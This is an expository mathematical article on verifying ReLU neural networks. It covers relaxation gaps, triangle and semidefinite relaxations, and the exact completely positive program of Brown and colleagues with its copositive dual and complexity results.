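# Exact Completely Positive Programs and Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying ReLU Networks

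## ReLU verification as an optimisation problem, and what a relaxation gap is

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network keeps its outputs within stated limits for every input in a stated set. Testing can miss an input that fails, because the set is usually infinite. Much of the theory concerns ReLU networks, which alternate linear maps with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 such networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, among other properties, that the system always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

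Verification is an optimisation problem if we find the worst output that the permitted inputs can produce and compare it with the limit. Solving this problem exactly is slow in the worst case, so many verifiers solve an easier problem, called a relaxation, whose answer is at least as bad as the true worst output. Some relaxations use semidefinite programming, which is optimisation over matrices. In *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) showed that these are relaxations of a matrix program that is exact and convex but intractable.

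### From a safety rule to a minimisation

In a feedforward network with n layers, layer i + 1 receives a vector hᵢ from the layer before it, computes the pre-activation values Wᵢhᵢ + bᵢ from a weight matrix Wᵢ and a bias vector bᵢ, and applies ReLU to each entry. The last layer omits the ReLU. The permitted inputs form a bounded polytope, {x : Ax ≤ a}, and the safety rule requires the output y to lie in a half-space, cᵀy ≥ d. A rule with several linear inequalities can be verified one inequality at a time. For an image classifier, the input set might be a small box around a given image, and cᵀy might be the score of the correct class minus the score of one rival, with d = 0. A ten-class problem then needs nine such checks.

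Brown and colleagues describe each neuron by two non-negative numbers, its positive part λ⁺ and its negative part λ⁻, whose difference λ⁺ − λ⁻ is the pre-activation value. The difference alone does not fix the pair, because adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. The complementarity constraint λ⁺λ⁻ = 0 removes that freedom: at least one of the two must vanish, so λ⁺ equals the ReLU output. The verification problem becomes

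```
OPT = minimise    cᵀ(λₙ⁺ − λₙ⁻)
      subject to  A(λ₀⁺ − λ₀⁻) ≤ a
                  λᵢ₊₁⁺ − λᵢ₊₁⁻ = Wᵢhᵢ + bᵢ    for every layer
                  λ⁺λ⁻ = 0                     for every neuron
                  λ⁺ ≥ 0,  λ⁻ ≥ 0
```

where h₀ is the input λ₀⁺ − λ₀⁻ itself and hᵢ = λᵢ⁺ at every hidden layer. The network is safe exactly when OPT ≥ d. Apart from the complementarity constraints everything here is linear, so the whole difficulty sits in those products.

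A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe. A sound verifier is complete if it also decides every case correctly, and incomplete if it sometimes fails to prove that a safe network is safe. Relaxation produces incomplete verifiers. It enlarges the feasible set until the problem becomes easy to solve. Every true network state remains feasible, so the new minimum p satisfies p ≤ OPT. If p ≥ d, then OPT ≥ d and the network is safe. If p < d, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unsafe, or it may be safe with p < d ≤ OPT. The difference OPT − p is the relaxation gap. The relaxation cannot certify a safe network whose margin OPT − d is smaller than this gap. For a maximisation problem, the inequalities reverse and the relaxation gives an upper bound.

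A simple example with one neuron is to maximise ReLU(x) − x/2 over x in [−1, 1]. The objective is x/2 for positive x and −x/2 for negative x, so it equals |x|/2, and its exact maximum is 1/2, attained at x = 1 and x = −1. In terms of the two parts, with x = λ⁺ − λ⁻, the objective is (λ⁺ + λ⁻)/2. Suppose the rule is that the objective must never exceed 0.6. The rule holds, and an upper bound of 0.55 would prove it, but an upper bound of 0.7 would not settle whether it holds.

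### Why exact answers are expensive

Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether some permitted input produces an output in a given set. NP-complete problems are the hardest among those whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and none has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. To show hardness, they translated 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-term clauses, into a network. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found faults in both halves of the proof. The proof of membership in NP uses a satisfying input as the evidence to check, without showing that a reasonably short one always exists. The hardness proof uses a small subnetwork meant to restrict each input to values near 0 or 1, but for the small tolerances in question, the subnetwork's output passes the test at every point of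 [0, 1].

Sälzer and Lange repaired both halves, so the claim stands, and they then proved it for much simpler networks. One hidden layer and one output suffice. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network computes

```
Σᵢ |xᵢ − 1/2|  −  Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ)
```

on the box [0, 1]ⁿ. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, and sⱼ adds up the three terms of clause j, counting xᵢ for a plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. The first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only when every xᵢ is 0 or 1. At such a corner the second sum is zero only if every clause contains a true term. Hence the network's output reaches n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution.

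The term |xᵢ − 1/2| is the one-neuron example with the input rescaled from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. It peaks at both ends of the interval, so maximising it means choosing xᵢ = 0 or xᵢ = 1. With n such terms there are 2ⁿ equally good corners, and the clauses determine which of them remain. Sälzer and Lange show that verification is still hard for deeper networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero.

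They also show that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded, because only a linear program remains once each neuron's state (active or inactive) is fixed. The difficulty comes from choosing among the on-off patterns, of which there are up to 2ᵏ for k neurons. Reluplex, the exact solver of Katz and colleagues, postpones these case splits and avoids many of them, which made it feasible to verify networks of 300 ReLU neurons. Even so, a single query on a network of that size with five inputs takes several hours, according to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019).

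The hardness result also implies that, unless P = NP, every polynomial-time relaxation has a gap on some network, because a polynomial-time relaxation with no gap on any network could be used to decide 3-SAT. Where the gaps occur and how large they are remain open questions.

### The triangle relaxation

The cheapest way to deal with a ReLU is to enclose its graph in a polygon. Suppose the pre-activation value z is known to lie between l and u. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0 the neuron is stable, its ReLU is linear on the whole interval, and no relaxation is needed. If l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable, and its graph consists of two segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). Any convex set that contains the graph must contain these three points and so the triangle between them. The triangle in turn contains both segments. It is therefore the convex hull of the graph, and its three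 sides give the inequalities

```
y ≥ 0,    y ≥ z,    y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).
```

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of this single input-output pair. It is loosest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows values up to −ul/(u − l).

For x in [−1, 1] the upper side is y ≤ (x + 1)/2. Substituting it into the objective of the one-neuron example gives y − x/2 ≤ 1/2, the exact value. The relaxation gap is zero because the relaxation optimises a linear objective over the convex hull of the whole feasible set. However, the objective is constant along the upper side, so a solver may return any point on it, including x = 0, y = 1/2, which gives the exact value but which no ReLU can produce.

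The agreement is easily lost, as an example in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows. The larger of two numbers x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1] is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which again needs one unstable neuron with pre-activation range [−1, 1]. The triangle is the same as before, but its upper side now gives the bound (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, while the true maximum is 1. At that corner the pre-activation value is 0, and the triangle permits an output of 1/2 because it constrains the output using only the pre-activation value, not x₂. Mao and colleagues obtain the exact bound by taking the convex hull of the neuron's output together with both x₂ and the pre-activation value. This adds the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which rules out the output of 1/2 at that corner.

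### The barrier for layer-wise relaxations

By 2019 many fast verifiers relied on linear bounds of this sort. Some solved the relaxed problem directly, and others used its dual, a companion maximisation in which every feasible point yields a valid lower bound. Salman and colleagues described these verifiers in one framework, in which each nonlinear layer is relaxed separately over a box of bounds for its pre-activation values. For ReLU, the tightest relaxation in the framework applies the triangle to every unstable neuron. They proved that even the Lagrangian dual of the original, non-convex problem has the same optimal value as this triangle relaxation, so faster algorithms and better dual variables can bring the dual bound closer to that value but not above it.

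To measure this loss, they solved the optimal relaxation exactly, including two linear programs per neuron for the bounds l and u, which took more than 22 CPU-years. One of their networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained on adversarial examples. With perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, an exact solver with a one-hour limit proved about 65.6% of the test images safe, while the optimal layer-wise relaxation proved 38.4% safe. So for at least 27% of the test images, the network is provably robust but the best relaxation in the framework cannot show it.

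That figure depends heavily on training. On a network of the same shape trained to do well under a relaxed bound, the relaxation certified 82.8% of images at the same perturbation size, and the exact solver certified 85.6%. Salman and colleagues also report that, for ordinarily or adversarially trained MNIST networks, certified safe radii are 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radii at which an attack succeeds. This is weaker evidence of a gap, because it rests on ten images and part of the difference may arise because the attack didn't find the nearest bad input.

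They name several sources of lost tightness: the box discards correlations between neurons of the same layer, loose bounds in early layers widen the triangles in later ones, and every unstable neuron adds its own loss. Later methods address the first. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited (2020)* still treats one neuron at a time but relaxes it jointly with its inputs, as in the example of the maximum, and its fast algorithm beat the best possible triangle-based one in experiments. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations (2023)* describes both this method and multi-neuron relaxations, which take the convex hull of several neurons in a layer at once.

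Mao and colleagues showed that a gap can remain even when a relaxation takes the exact convex hull of every layer. In their example, the first layer maps the square [−1, 1]² onto a non-convex region that includes the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose minimum over this region is 1. The region's convex hull contains (1, 1), where the function is 0, so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Treating blocks of consecutive layers jointly does not remove the gap either, as long as each block is limited to a fixed fraction of the network smaller than the whole, because one can insert layers that do nothing between the first layer and the remaining ones until no block spans both.

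Mao and colleagues call this a universal convex barrier and conclude that it essentially rules out complete verifiers based solely on a convex relaxation. The phrase is too broad outside their setting, because their theorems concern linear constraints that each cover only part of the network's depth. The convex hull of the entire network is exact, as they note, and so is the completely positive program of Brown and colleagues, but neither is tractable. The theorems also show only that each relaxation is inexact on some network constructed for the purpose, so they imply little about the size of the gap on a typical network.

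The usual remedy for an inconclusive bound is branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases and relaxes each one separately. In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) say that modern verifiers use it by default, and that it is effective in many settings but exponential in the worst case. Mao and colleagues prove that the hull-per-layer relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron one under their stopping rules, and that it needs exponentially fewer on some networks. However, each of its cases takes more computation to solve.

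### Lifting: products become matrix entries

Semidefinite relaxations start from the complementarity constraint λ⁺λ⁻ = 0. Because this constraint is quadratic, linear inequalities in the original variables can only enclose the set of points that satisfy it. Lifting replaces each product of variables with a new variable, which makes the constraint linear.

Collect all the variables in a vector λ, append the constant 1, and multiply the resulting column by its own transpose. The product is a symmetric matrix that contains every λᵢλⱼ, every λᵢ and the number 1. Now replace it by a matrix of unknowns, the lifted matrix, in which a block Λ stands for the pairwise products. For one neuron it is

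```
P    R    λ⁺
R    Q    λ⁻
λ⁺   λ⁻   1
```

where P = Λ[λ⁺, λ⁺] stands for the square of λ⁺, Q = Λ[λ⁻, λ⁻] for the square of λ⁻, and R = Λ[λ⁺, λ⁻] for the product of the two. Complementarity then reads Λ[λ⁺, λ⁻] = 0, a linear equation. So far nothing has become easier, because the entries of Λ must still equal the products they stand for. That requirement amounts to two conditions: the lifted matrix is positive semidefinite, and it has rank one. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Equivalently, M = BBᵀ for some real matrix B, which makes M a sum of outer products bbᵀ, one for each column b of B. Rank one means that a single such term suffices.

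The positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, so the rank condition is the non-convex part. The standard relaxation, named after Shor, drops this condition. Every true network state still yields a feasible matrix, so the minimum is again a valid lower bound, and interior-point methods can compute it in polynomial time. However, the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons. Zhang and colleagues credit Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) with the first relaxation of this kind for ReLU networks.

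In the one-neuron example, the two optimal inputs give the column vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which produce the first two matrices below. The third matrix is the average of the first two and is allowed only when the rank condition is dropped.

```
x = 1          x = −1         average
1  0  1        0  0  0        1/2   0    1/2
0  0  0        0  1  1        0     1/2  1/2
1  0  1        0  1  1        1/2   1/2  1
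```

The average has rank two. Its last column gives λ⁺ = λ⁻ = 1/2, whose product is 1/4, but the entry that stands for this product is 0. The column describes a neuron with pre-activation value 0 and output 1/2, the same impossible state that the triangle's upper side contained. The objective is still 1/2, the exact value. In general, averaging true states does not loosen the bound, because a linear objective then equals the average of its values at those states, which cannot be better than the best of them.

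Relaxation gaps come from lifted matrices that are not mixtures of true states. A constraint on the lifted matrix applies to the sum of the outer products and need not hold for each one. If λ⁺λ⁻ is 1 in one term and −1 in another, the sum is the required 0 even though neither term describes a ReLU. In a network with several neurons, there may be no other decomposition that avoids this problem. Brown and colleagues attribute relaxation gaps to this mismatch between the sum and its terms. Requiring every term to have nonnegative entries prevents the cancellation, and the matrices that can still be written as such sums form the completely positive cone.

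The triangle relaxation remains useful after lifting. Salman and colleagues observe that semidefinite relaxations fall outside their barrier because these relaxations account for interactions between neurons in a layer, yet the triangle can give the tighter bound when a layer has only one neuron. A verifier can use both by adding the triangle's upper side as another linear constraint on the lifted matrix.

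## Rewriting the problem as an exact completely positive program

A symmetric matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of outer products zzᵀ of vectors z with non-negative entries. Adding two of these matrices or multiplying one by a non-negative number gives another, so they form a convex cone, which is also closed. A completely positive program minimises a linear function over the matrices in this cone that satisfy given linear equations. The exact program of Brown and colleagues has this form.

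### The construction

The program comes out of the original problem in five steps.

1. Split every neuron, including the inputs and outputs, into its positive and negative parts. A network with N neurons gives 2N variables.
2. Add a slack variable to each of the m input inequalities, so that A(λ₀⁺ − λ₀⁻) + s = a with s ≥ 0. Collect λ⁺, λ⁻ and s in one vector λ with 2N + m entries.
3. Write each input equation and each layer equation λᵢ₊₁⁺ − λᵢ₊₁⁻ − Wᵢhᵢ = bᵢ as a set of rows Vλ = v, where V is a row vector and v a number. Add to each row its self-quadratic partner VΛVᵀ = v², the lifted form of (Vλ)² = v². The two together are the paired constraints.
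4. Set the entry Λ[λ⁺, λ⁻] to zero for every neuron.
5. Require the lifted matrix, with a 1 in its last corner, to be completely positive.

The result is

```
OPT_CPP = minimise    cᵀ(λₙ⁺ − λₙ⁻)
          subject to  Vλ = v,   VΛVᵀ = v²    for every input row and layer row
                      Λ[λ⁺, λ⁻] = 0          for every neuron

                      Λ    λ
                      λᵀ   1                 completely positive
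```

The program needs no separate condition λ ≥ 0, because a completely positive matrix has no negative entries. For a network with two inputs, ten hidden neurons, one output and a box of permitted inputs, N is 13 and m is 4, so the lifted matrix has 31 rows and 496 distinct entries. Apart from the fixed corner, the program has 43 equations: 15 linear ones, their 15 partners and 13 complementarity constraints.

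In the first layer, h₀ is the input itself, so the equation is λ₁⁺ − λ₁⁻ − W₀(λ₀⁺ − λ₀⁻) = b₀. Brown and colleagues print the optimisation problem with λ₀⁺ in place of λ₀⁺ − λ₀⁻. This is a slip of notation, since their definition of the network applies W₀ to the input, but anyone who copies the formula will verify a different network, one that replaces negative inputs with zero. For example, the network −ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1] has a minimum of −1. Under the printed formula, the neuron receives −λ₀⁺, which is never positive, so the output is 0 for every input. A verifier using this formula would wrongly confirm that the output is at least −1/2. The slip makes no difference if the inputs cannot be negative, as with pixel intensities.

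### The one-neuron example in full

The example maximises ReLU(x) − x/2 over x in [−1, 1]. Since the neuron's pre-activation value is x itself, one pair (λ⁺, λ⁻) serves for both the input and the neuron. The two input inequalities, x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ 1, need slack variables s₁ and s₂. The program is

```
maximise    (λ⁺ + λ⁻)/2
subject to  λ⁺ − λ⁻ + s₁ = 1
            λ⁻ − λ⁺ + s₂ = 1
            Λ[λ⁺,λ⁺] + Λ[λ⁻,λ⁻] + Λ[s₁,s₁]
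                − 2Λ[λ⁺,λ⁻] + 2Λ[λ⁺,s₁] − 2Λ[λ⁻,s₁] = 1
            Λ[λ⁺,λ⁺] + Λ[λ⁻,λ⁻] + Λ[s₂,s₂]
                − 2Λ[λ⁺,λ⁻] − 2Λ[λ⁺,s₂] + 2Λ[λ⁻,s₂] = 1
            Λ[λ⁺,λ⁻] = 0
            the 5 × 5 lifted matrix of (λ⁺, λ⁻, s₁, s₂, 1) is completely positive
```

The optimal inputs x = 1 and x = −1 correspond to the vectors (1, 0, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2, 0, 1). Each vector's outer product with itself is feasible, and so is the average of the two products:

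```
        λ⁺    λ⁻    s₁    s₂    1
λ⁺     1/2    0     0     1    1/2
λ⁻      0    1/2    1     0    1/2
s₁      0     1     2     0     1
s₂      1     0     0     2     1
1      1/2   1/2    1     1     1
```

The first self-quadratic equation, for instance, is 1/2 + 1/2 + 2 − 0 + 0 − 2 = 1. The factors of this matrix are the two vectors divided by √2. Each has weight entry 1/√2, and the squared weights sum to 1.

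### Paired constraints bind every factor

The program is exact only if each factor, and not just the sum of the factors, describes a network state. For a linear equality Vλ = v, the self-quadratic partner VΛVᵀ = v² extends the constraint from the sum to each factor. If the lifted matrix is a sum of outer products of factors (λ⁽ᵏ⁾, ξ⁽ᵏ⁾), where ξ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the weight entry, then by Theorem 4.2 of Brown and colleagues, both equalities hold exactly when Vλ⁽ᵏ⁾ = ξ⁽ᵏ⁾v for every k.

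For the proof, compare the blocks of the matrix with the sum:

```
Σ (ξ⁽ᵏ⁾)² = 1,     Σ ξ⁽ᵏ⁾λ⁽ᵏ⁾ = λ,     Σ λ⁽ᵏ⁾(λ⁽ᵏ⁾)ᵀ = Λ
```

Write tₖ for the number Vλ⁽ᵏ⁾. The linear equality becomes Σ ξ⁽ᵏ⁾tₖ = v and its partner becomes Σ tₖ² = v². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

```
v² = (Σ ξ⁽ᵏ⁾tₖ)²  ≤  Σ (ξ⁽ᵏ⁾)² · Σ tₖ²  =  1 · v²
```

Both ends are equal, so the inequality holds with equality, which happens only if the tₖ are proportional to the weights, that is, tₖ = αξ⁽ᵏ⁾ for some α. Substituting this into the linear equality gives v = α Σ (ξ⁽ᵏ⁾)² = α. Conversely, if tₖ = ξ⁽ᵏ⁾v for every k, then Σ ξ⁽ᵏ⁾tₖ = v and Σ tₖ² = v², because the squared weights sum to 1.

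The theorem can be read in terms of probability, with the squared weights as probabilities and tₖ/ξ⁽ᵏ⁾ as the value of Vλ for factor k once that factor is scaled to have weight 1. If all the weights are non-zero, the linear equality fixes the mean of these values at v, and the partner fixes the mean of their squares at v². Their variance is therefore zero, so they all equal v.

The proof doesn't use the signs of the entries, so, as Brown and colleagues point out, the result holds for any positive semidefinite lifted matrix. It therefore still applies when a solver works with a larger cone. For an input inequality, however, the row V includes a slack variable, and the theorem guarantees only that each factor satisfies the equation containing that variable. The factor satisfies the inequality itself if its slack entry is non-negative, which complete positivity ensures.

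### Why the program is exact

A forward pass of the network gives a non-negative vector λ that satisfies all the original constraints. The outer product of (λ, 1) with itself is feasible for the completely positive program and has the same objective value, so OPT_CPP ≤ OPT. It remains to show that OPT_CPP ≥ OPT.

Any feasible lifted matrix is a sum of outer products of non-negative factors. Complementarity requires the products λ⁺⁽ᵏ⁾λ⁻⁽ᵏ⁾ to sum to zero at each neuron. None of these products is negative, so each one is zero, and each factor satisfies complementarity by itself. By Theorem 4.2, each factor also satisfies every linear equation, with the right-hand side multiplied by that factor's weight.

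Suppose first that a factor has positive weight. Dividing it by that weight gives a non-negative vector μ⁽ᵏ⁾ that satisfies Vμ⁽ᵏ⁾ = v and complementarity. Its slack entries are non-negative, so its input lies in the permitted polytope. The layer equations and complementarity then determine the values of all later neurons exactly as in the network, so μ⁽ᵏ⁾ represents a forward pass.

Suppose a factor has weight zero, and call its other entries d. Every linear equation holds for d with right-hand side 0. Let u = d₀⁺ − d₀⁻ be its input part. The input rows give Au + s = 0 with s ≥ 0, so Au ≤ 0. At least one factor has positive weight, since the squares sum to 1, and that factor gives a permitted input x. If u were not zero, x + tu would be a permitted input for every t ≥ 0, which is impossible because the input set is bounded. So u = 0, and therefore s = 0 and d₀⁺ = d₀⁻. By complementarity,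 the product of d₀⁺ and d₀⁻ is zero at every input neuron, so both are zero. The first layer equation then gives d₁⁺ − d₁⁻ = W₀u = 0, and d₁⁺ and d₁⁻ are zero by complementarity too. The same argument applies to each later layer, since its input is zero, so the whole factor is zero.

Only factors of positive weight remain, and the lifted matrix is

```
Σ (ξ⁽ᵏ⁾)² (μ⁽ᵏ⁾, 1)(μ⁽ᵏ⁾, 1)ᵀ
```

where each (μ⁽ᵏ⁾, 1) is a column vector. The coefficients are positive and sum to 1, so this is a convex combination of the matrices of forward passes. The objective is linear and therefore equals the same weighted average of the outputs of those passes. None of them is below OPT, hence OPT_CPP ≥ OPT, and the two values agree.

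By the same argument, if the average of the outputs equals OPT, then every forward pass in the average attains OPT. The column λ of an optimal matrix is therefore a mixture of worst-case states, but it need not be a state, as with the averaged matrix in the one-neuron example. Recovering a worst-case input from the mixture requires finding the matrix's factors.

### Burer's theorem and its boundedness condition

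Brown and colleagues give a much shorter proof by applying a general optimisation theorem from Burer's *On the copositive representation of binary and continuous nonconvex quadratic programs* (2009). Burer studied problems with a quadratic objective, linear equations and non-negative variables, some of which may be restricted to 0 or 1. He proved that every such problem has a completely positive formulation. Researchers had previously found these formulations for only a few NP-hard problems, such as finding the largest stable set in a graph. Burer's Theorem 3.2 extends the result to problems with complementarity constraints.

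The first half of Burer's proof is the same as that of the direct proof. He squares every linear equation, uses the equality case of Cauchy–Schwarz to pass from the sum to its factors, and separates factors of positive weight from those of zero weight. He then handles the zero-weight factors differently. Let L be the set of non-negative vectors that satisfy the linear equations, without requiring complementarity. A zero-weight factor is a direction in which L extends to infinity. Burer needs each such direction to be zero in every variable that appears in a complementarity constraint, and Theorem 3.2 guarantees this by assuming that those variables are bounded in L.

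Brown and colleagues say that this assumption follows from the bounded input set, because one can propagate the input bounds forward to bound every neuron. But forward propagation relies on λ⁺ being the ReLU output, which is true only because of complementarity. L does not impose complementarity, so the two parts of a neuron can grow together. In the one-neuron example, adding the same t ≥ 0 to λ⁺ and λ⁻ changes neither linear equation, so L contains the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) and both variables are unbounded. The condition of Theorem 3.2 therefore fails for the program as written, and the citation does not prove the claim. The claim still holds by the direct proof, which imposes complementarity on the zero-weight factors as well, and complementarity excludes (1, 1, 0, 0).

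There are two other ways to repair the argument. One is to compute an upper bound for each λ⁺ and λ⁻ by forward propagation and add it to the program as a linear constraint, with its own slack variable and self-quadratic partner. Then L is bounded and Burer's theorem applies, but to a larger program. The other is to use a stronger theorem from *On QPCCs, QCQPs and Completely Positive Programs*, in which Bai, Mitchell and Pang (2014) proved exactness for complementarity constraints without any boundedness assumption. They showed that the zero-weight factors of a feasible matrix must satisfy complementarity, so only directions that satisfy it matter. Their remaining condition is that the quadratic part of the objective is non-negative along these directions, which holds trivially because the verification objective is linear. Their theorem also covers an unbounded input polytope, where the two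 optimal values are either equal or both minus infinity.

For quadratic objectives the condition cannot simply be dropped, as an example of Bai and colleagues shows. They minimise −x₂² over non-negative variables subject to

```
x₁ + x₂ − x₃ = 3,     x₁ − x₄ = 2,     x₁x₂ = 0
```

The second equation makes x₁ at least 2, so x₂ must be 0 and the minimum is 0. The direction (0, 1, 1, 0) satisfies complementarity and both linear equations with their right-hand sides set to 0. It can therefore enter the lifted matrix as a zero-weight factor of any size, which makes the completely positive program unbounded below. No feasible point of the original problem can move in that direction, because x₁ is always positive.

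*A note on Burer's copositive representation of mixed-binary QPs* (2009) gives a geometric account of the zero-weight factors in Burer's original setting. Adding the lifted directions to the lifted feasible set gives exactly the closure of that set. In verification with bounded inputs, the forward passes already form a closed and bounded set and the only admissible direction is zero, so this step adds nothing.

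### Where the hardness has gone

The new program is convex, so every local minimum is global, and its equations are linear. But it still answers the same NP-complete question. Burer describes the formulation as a way to "package" the difficulty inside the cone. An algorithm that could quickly tell whether a matrix is completely positive would make the rest of the problem manageable.

A fast algorithm for testing membership in the completely positive cone is unlikely to exist, because the problem is NP-hard. Many researchers believed that someone had already proved this, but Dickinson and Gijben (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Membership Problems for the Completely Positive Cone*, were the first to work out the details. They reduce from the stable set problem, which asks whether a graph has t vertices with no edge between any two of them. The size of the largest stable set equals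 the maximum sum of the entries of a completely positive matrix X, subject to the condition that the diagonal entries of X, plus its entries at the positions where the graph's adjacency matrix has a 1, sum to 1. A stable set of size α attains the value α with the matrix that has 1/α in every position whose row and column both belong to the set, and 0 elsewhere. By known results on convex optimisation, a fast membership test would give a fast way to approximate this maximum closely enough to identify its exact value, since it is a whole number.

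Dickinson and Gijben also proved NP-hardness for the weak version of the problem, in which the algorithm may give either answer for matrices within a stated distance of the cone's boundary. Allowing small numerical errors therefore does not remove the difficulty. They left open whether testing membership in the cone is in NP. The natural evidence for membership is a list of non-negative factors, and they knew of no proof that a reasonably short list always exists. Sälzer and Lange showed, however, that verification itself is in NP.

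These results concern matrices of growing size. Brown and colleagues note that a matrix with at most four rows is completely positive exactly when it is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries, which is easy to test. The matrix in the one-neuron program already has five rows, including those for its two slack variables.

### The copositive dual

The dual of a completely positive program is a maximisation over the cone of copositive matrices. A symmetric matrix Q is copositive if zᵀQz ≥ 0 for every vector z with no negative entries. This is weaker than positive semidefiniteness, which requires the same inequality for all vectors. A completely positive matrix is a sum of terms zzᵀ, where each z has no negative entries, so its inner product with a copositive matrix Q is a sum of non-negative numbers zᵀQz. Each cone consists of exactly those symmetric matrices that have a non-negative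 inner product with every matrix in the other.

For verification, a dual solution is a proof of a bound β. It starts from the expression ξcᵀλ − βξ², where cᵀλ now stands for the whole objective and ξ takes the place of the constant 1. To this it adds multiples of terms that vanish for every forward pass when ξ = 1:

```
ξVλ − vξ²,     (Vλ)² − v²ξ²,     λ⁺λ⁻
```

If the result is non-negative for all non-negative λ and ξ, then setting ξ = 1 and λ to the values from any forward pass gives cᵀλ ≥ β. The dual problem is to find the largest β that can be proved this way.

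In the one-neuron example the inequality reverses, because the objective is a maximum. The rule that the objective never exceeds 0.6 has the following proof:

```
0.6ξ² − ξ(λ⁺ + λ⁻)/2 + 2λ⁺λ⁻
    + (5/8)(λ⁺ − λ⁻ + s₁ − ξ)² + (5/8)(λ⁻ − λ⁺ + s₂ − ξ)²  ≥  0
```

for all non-negative λ⁺, λ⁻, s₁, s₂ and ξ. For a true state with ξ = 1, the last three terms vanish and the inequality says that (λ⁺ + λ⁻)/2 ≤ 0.6. The squares are legitimate because each one is a combination of a linear equality and its self-quadratic partner. The critical case is λ⁻ = 0 and λ⁺ = ξ + e with e > 0, where the input is slightly too large. The best choice of slack variables then reduces the expression to (ξ − 5e/2)²/10, which is never negative. The expression is copositive but not positive semidefinite: it equals −2 at λ⁺ = 1, λ⁻ = −1, s₁ = −2, s₂ = 2, ξ = 0.

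Replacing 0.6 by 1/2 + ε and 5/8 by 1/(16ε) gives a proof for every ε > 0, so the dual bounds come arbitrarily close to 1/2, but none reaches it. An expression that proved the bound 1/2 would be zero at both optimal states. Since it is never negative, its slope there would also be zero in every variable with a positive value. At x = −1, s₁ is positive, so the slope contributed by the first pair of constraints must be zero. At x = 1, the same holds for s₂ and the second pair. The slope in λ⁺ at x = 1 then comes only from the objective and equals −1/2, which is a contradiction.

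For problems over cones, the dual bounds do not always approach the exact value. Burer notes that guaranteeing this generally requires an interior feasible point in the primal or the dual, and he shows that his completely positive program never has one. For verification, the dual has one because the set of feasible lifted matrices is non-empty and, by the zero-weight argument, bounded. In *A Copositive Framework for Analysis of Hybrid Ising-Classical Algorithms*, Brown, Bernal Neira and colleagues (2022) show that the copositive dual is exact for many quadratic programs with binary variables. They solve the dual by a cutting-plane method, which repeatedly generates a candidate matrix, checks whether it is copositive and adds a constraint if it is not. Everything except the copositivity checks takes polynomial time, so for NP-hard problems the difficulty lies in those checks.

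Murty and Kabadi proved in 1987 that testing copositivity is co-NP-complete. If a matrix Q is not copositive, there is short evidence of this, such as a non-negative vector z with zᵀQz < 0, but there may be no short evidence that a matrix is copositive. Dickinson and Gijben give a compact alternative proof that the test is NP-hard. A graph with adjacency matrix G has a stable set of size t exactly when the matrix (t − 1/2)(I + G) − E is not copositive, where E is the matrix of ones. For two unconnected vertices and t = 2, the matrix has 1/2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, and the vector (1, 1) gives −1. If an edge joins the vertices, the graph has no stable set of size 2, and the matrix is copositive because every entry is 1/2.

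In general, passing to the dual cannot avoid the hardness. *The Computational Complexity of Duality* (2016) proves that the weak membership problem for a cone is NP-hard if and only if it is NP-hard for the dual cone.

### Comparison with a mixed-integer program

Many exact verifiers use a different formulation, a mixed-integer linear program, which gives each unstable neuron a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's pre-activation value lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints are

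```
0 ≤ λ⁺ ≤ uδ,     0 ≤ λ⁻ ≤ −l(1 − δ),     δ ∈ {0, 1}
```

Setting δ = 1 forces λ⁻ to be zero, and δ = 0 forces λ⁺ to be zero, so the binary variable enforces complementarity. Everything else is linear, and the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The hardness is again in choosing among the on-off patterns, which δ now encodes. Brown and colleagues observe that the solvers all ultimately rely on exhaustive search, however they compute bounds and choose branches.

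The completely positive program contains no discrete choices and does not need l and u in advance. But the size of its matrix variable grows with the square of the number of neurons, and there is no efficient way to test whether a matrix belongs to its cone. The program has no evident advantage for computing the exact answer, and Brown and colleagues use a mixed-integer solver to find the true minima for their experiments.

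The two formulations are nevertheless closely related. Burer's theorem for binary variables converts the mixed-integer program into a completely positive one by adding the equation Λ[δ, δ] = δ, the lifted form of δ² = δ. His boundedness condition holds here because the constraint δ ≤ 1 bounds each binary variable in L. The complementarity constraints are no longer needed, but each unstable neuron requires an additional binary variable and several slack variables.

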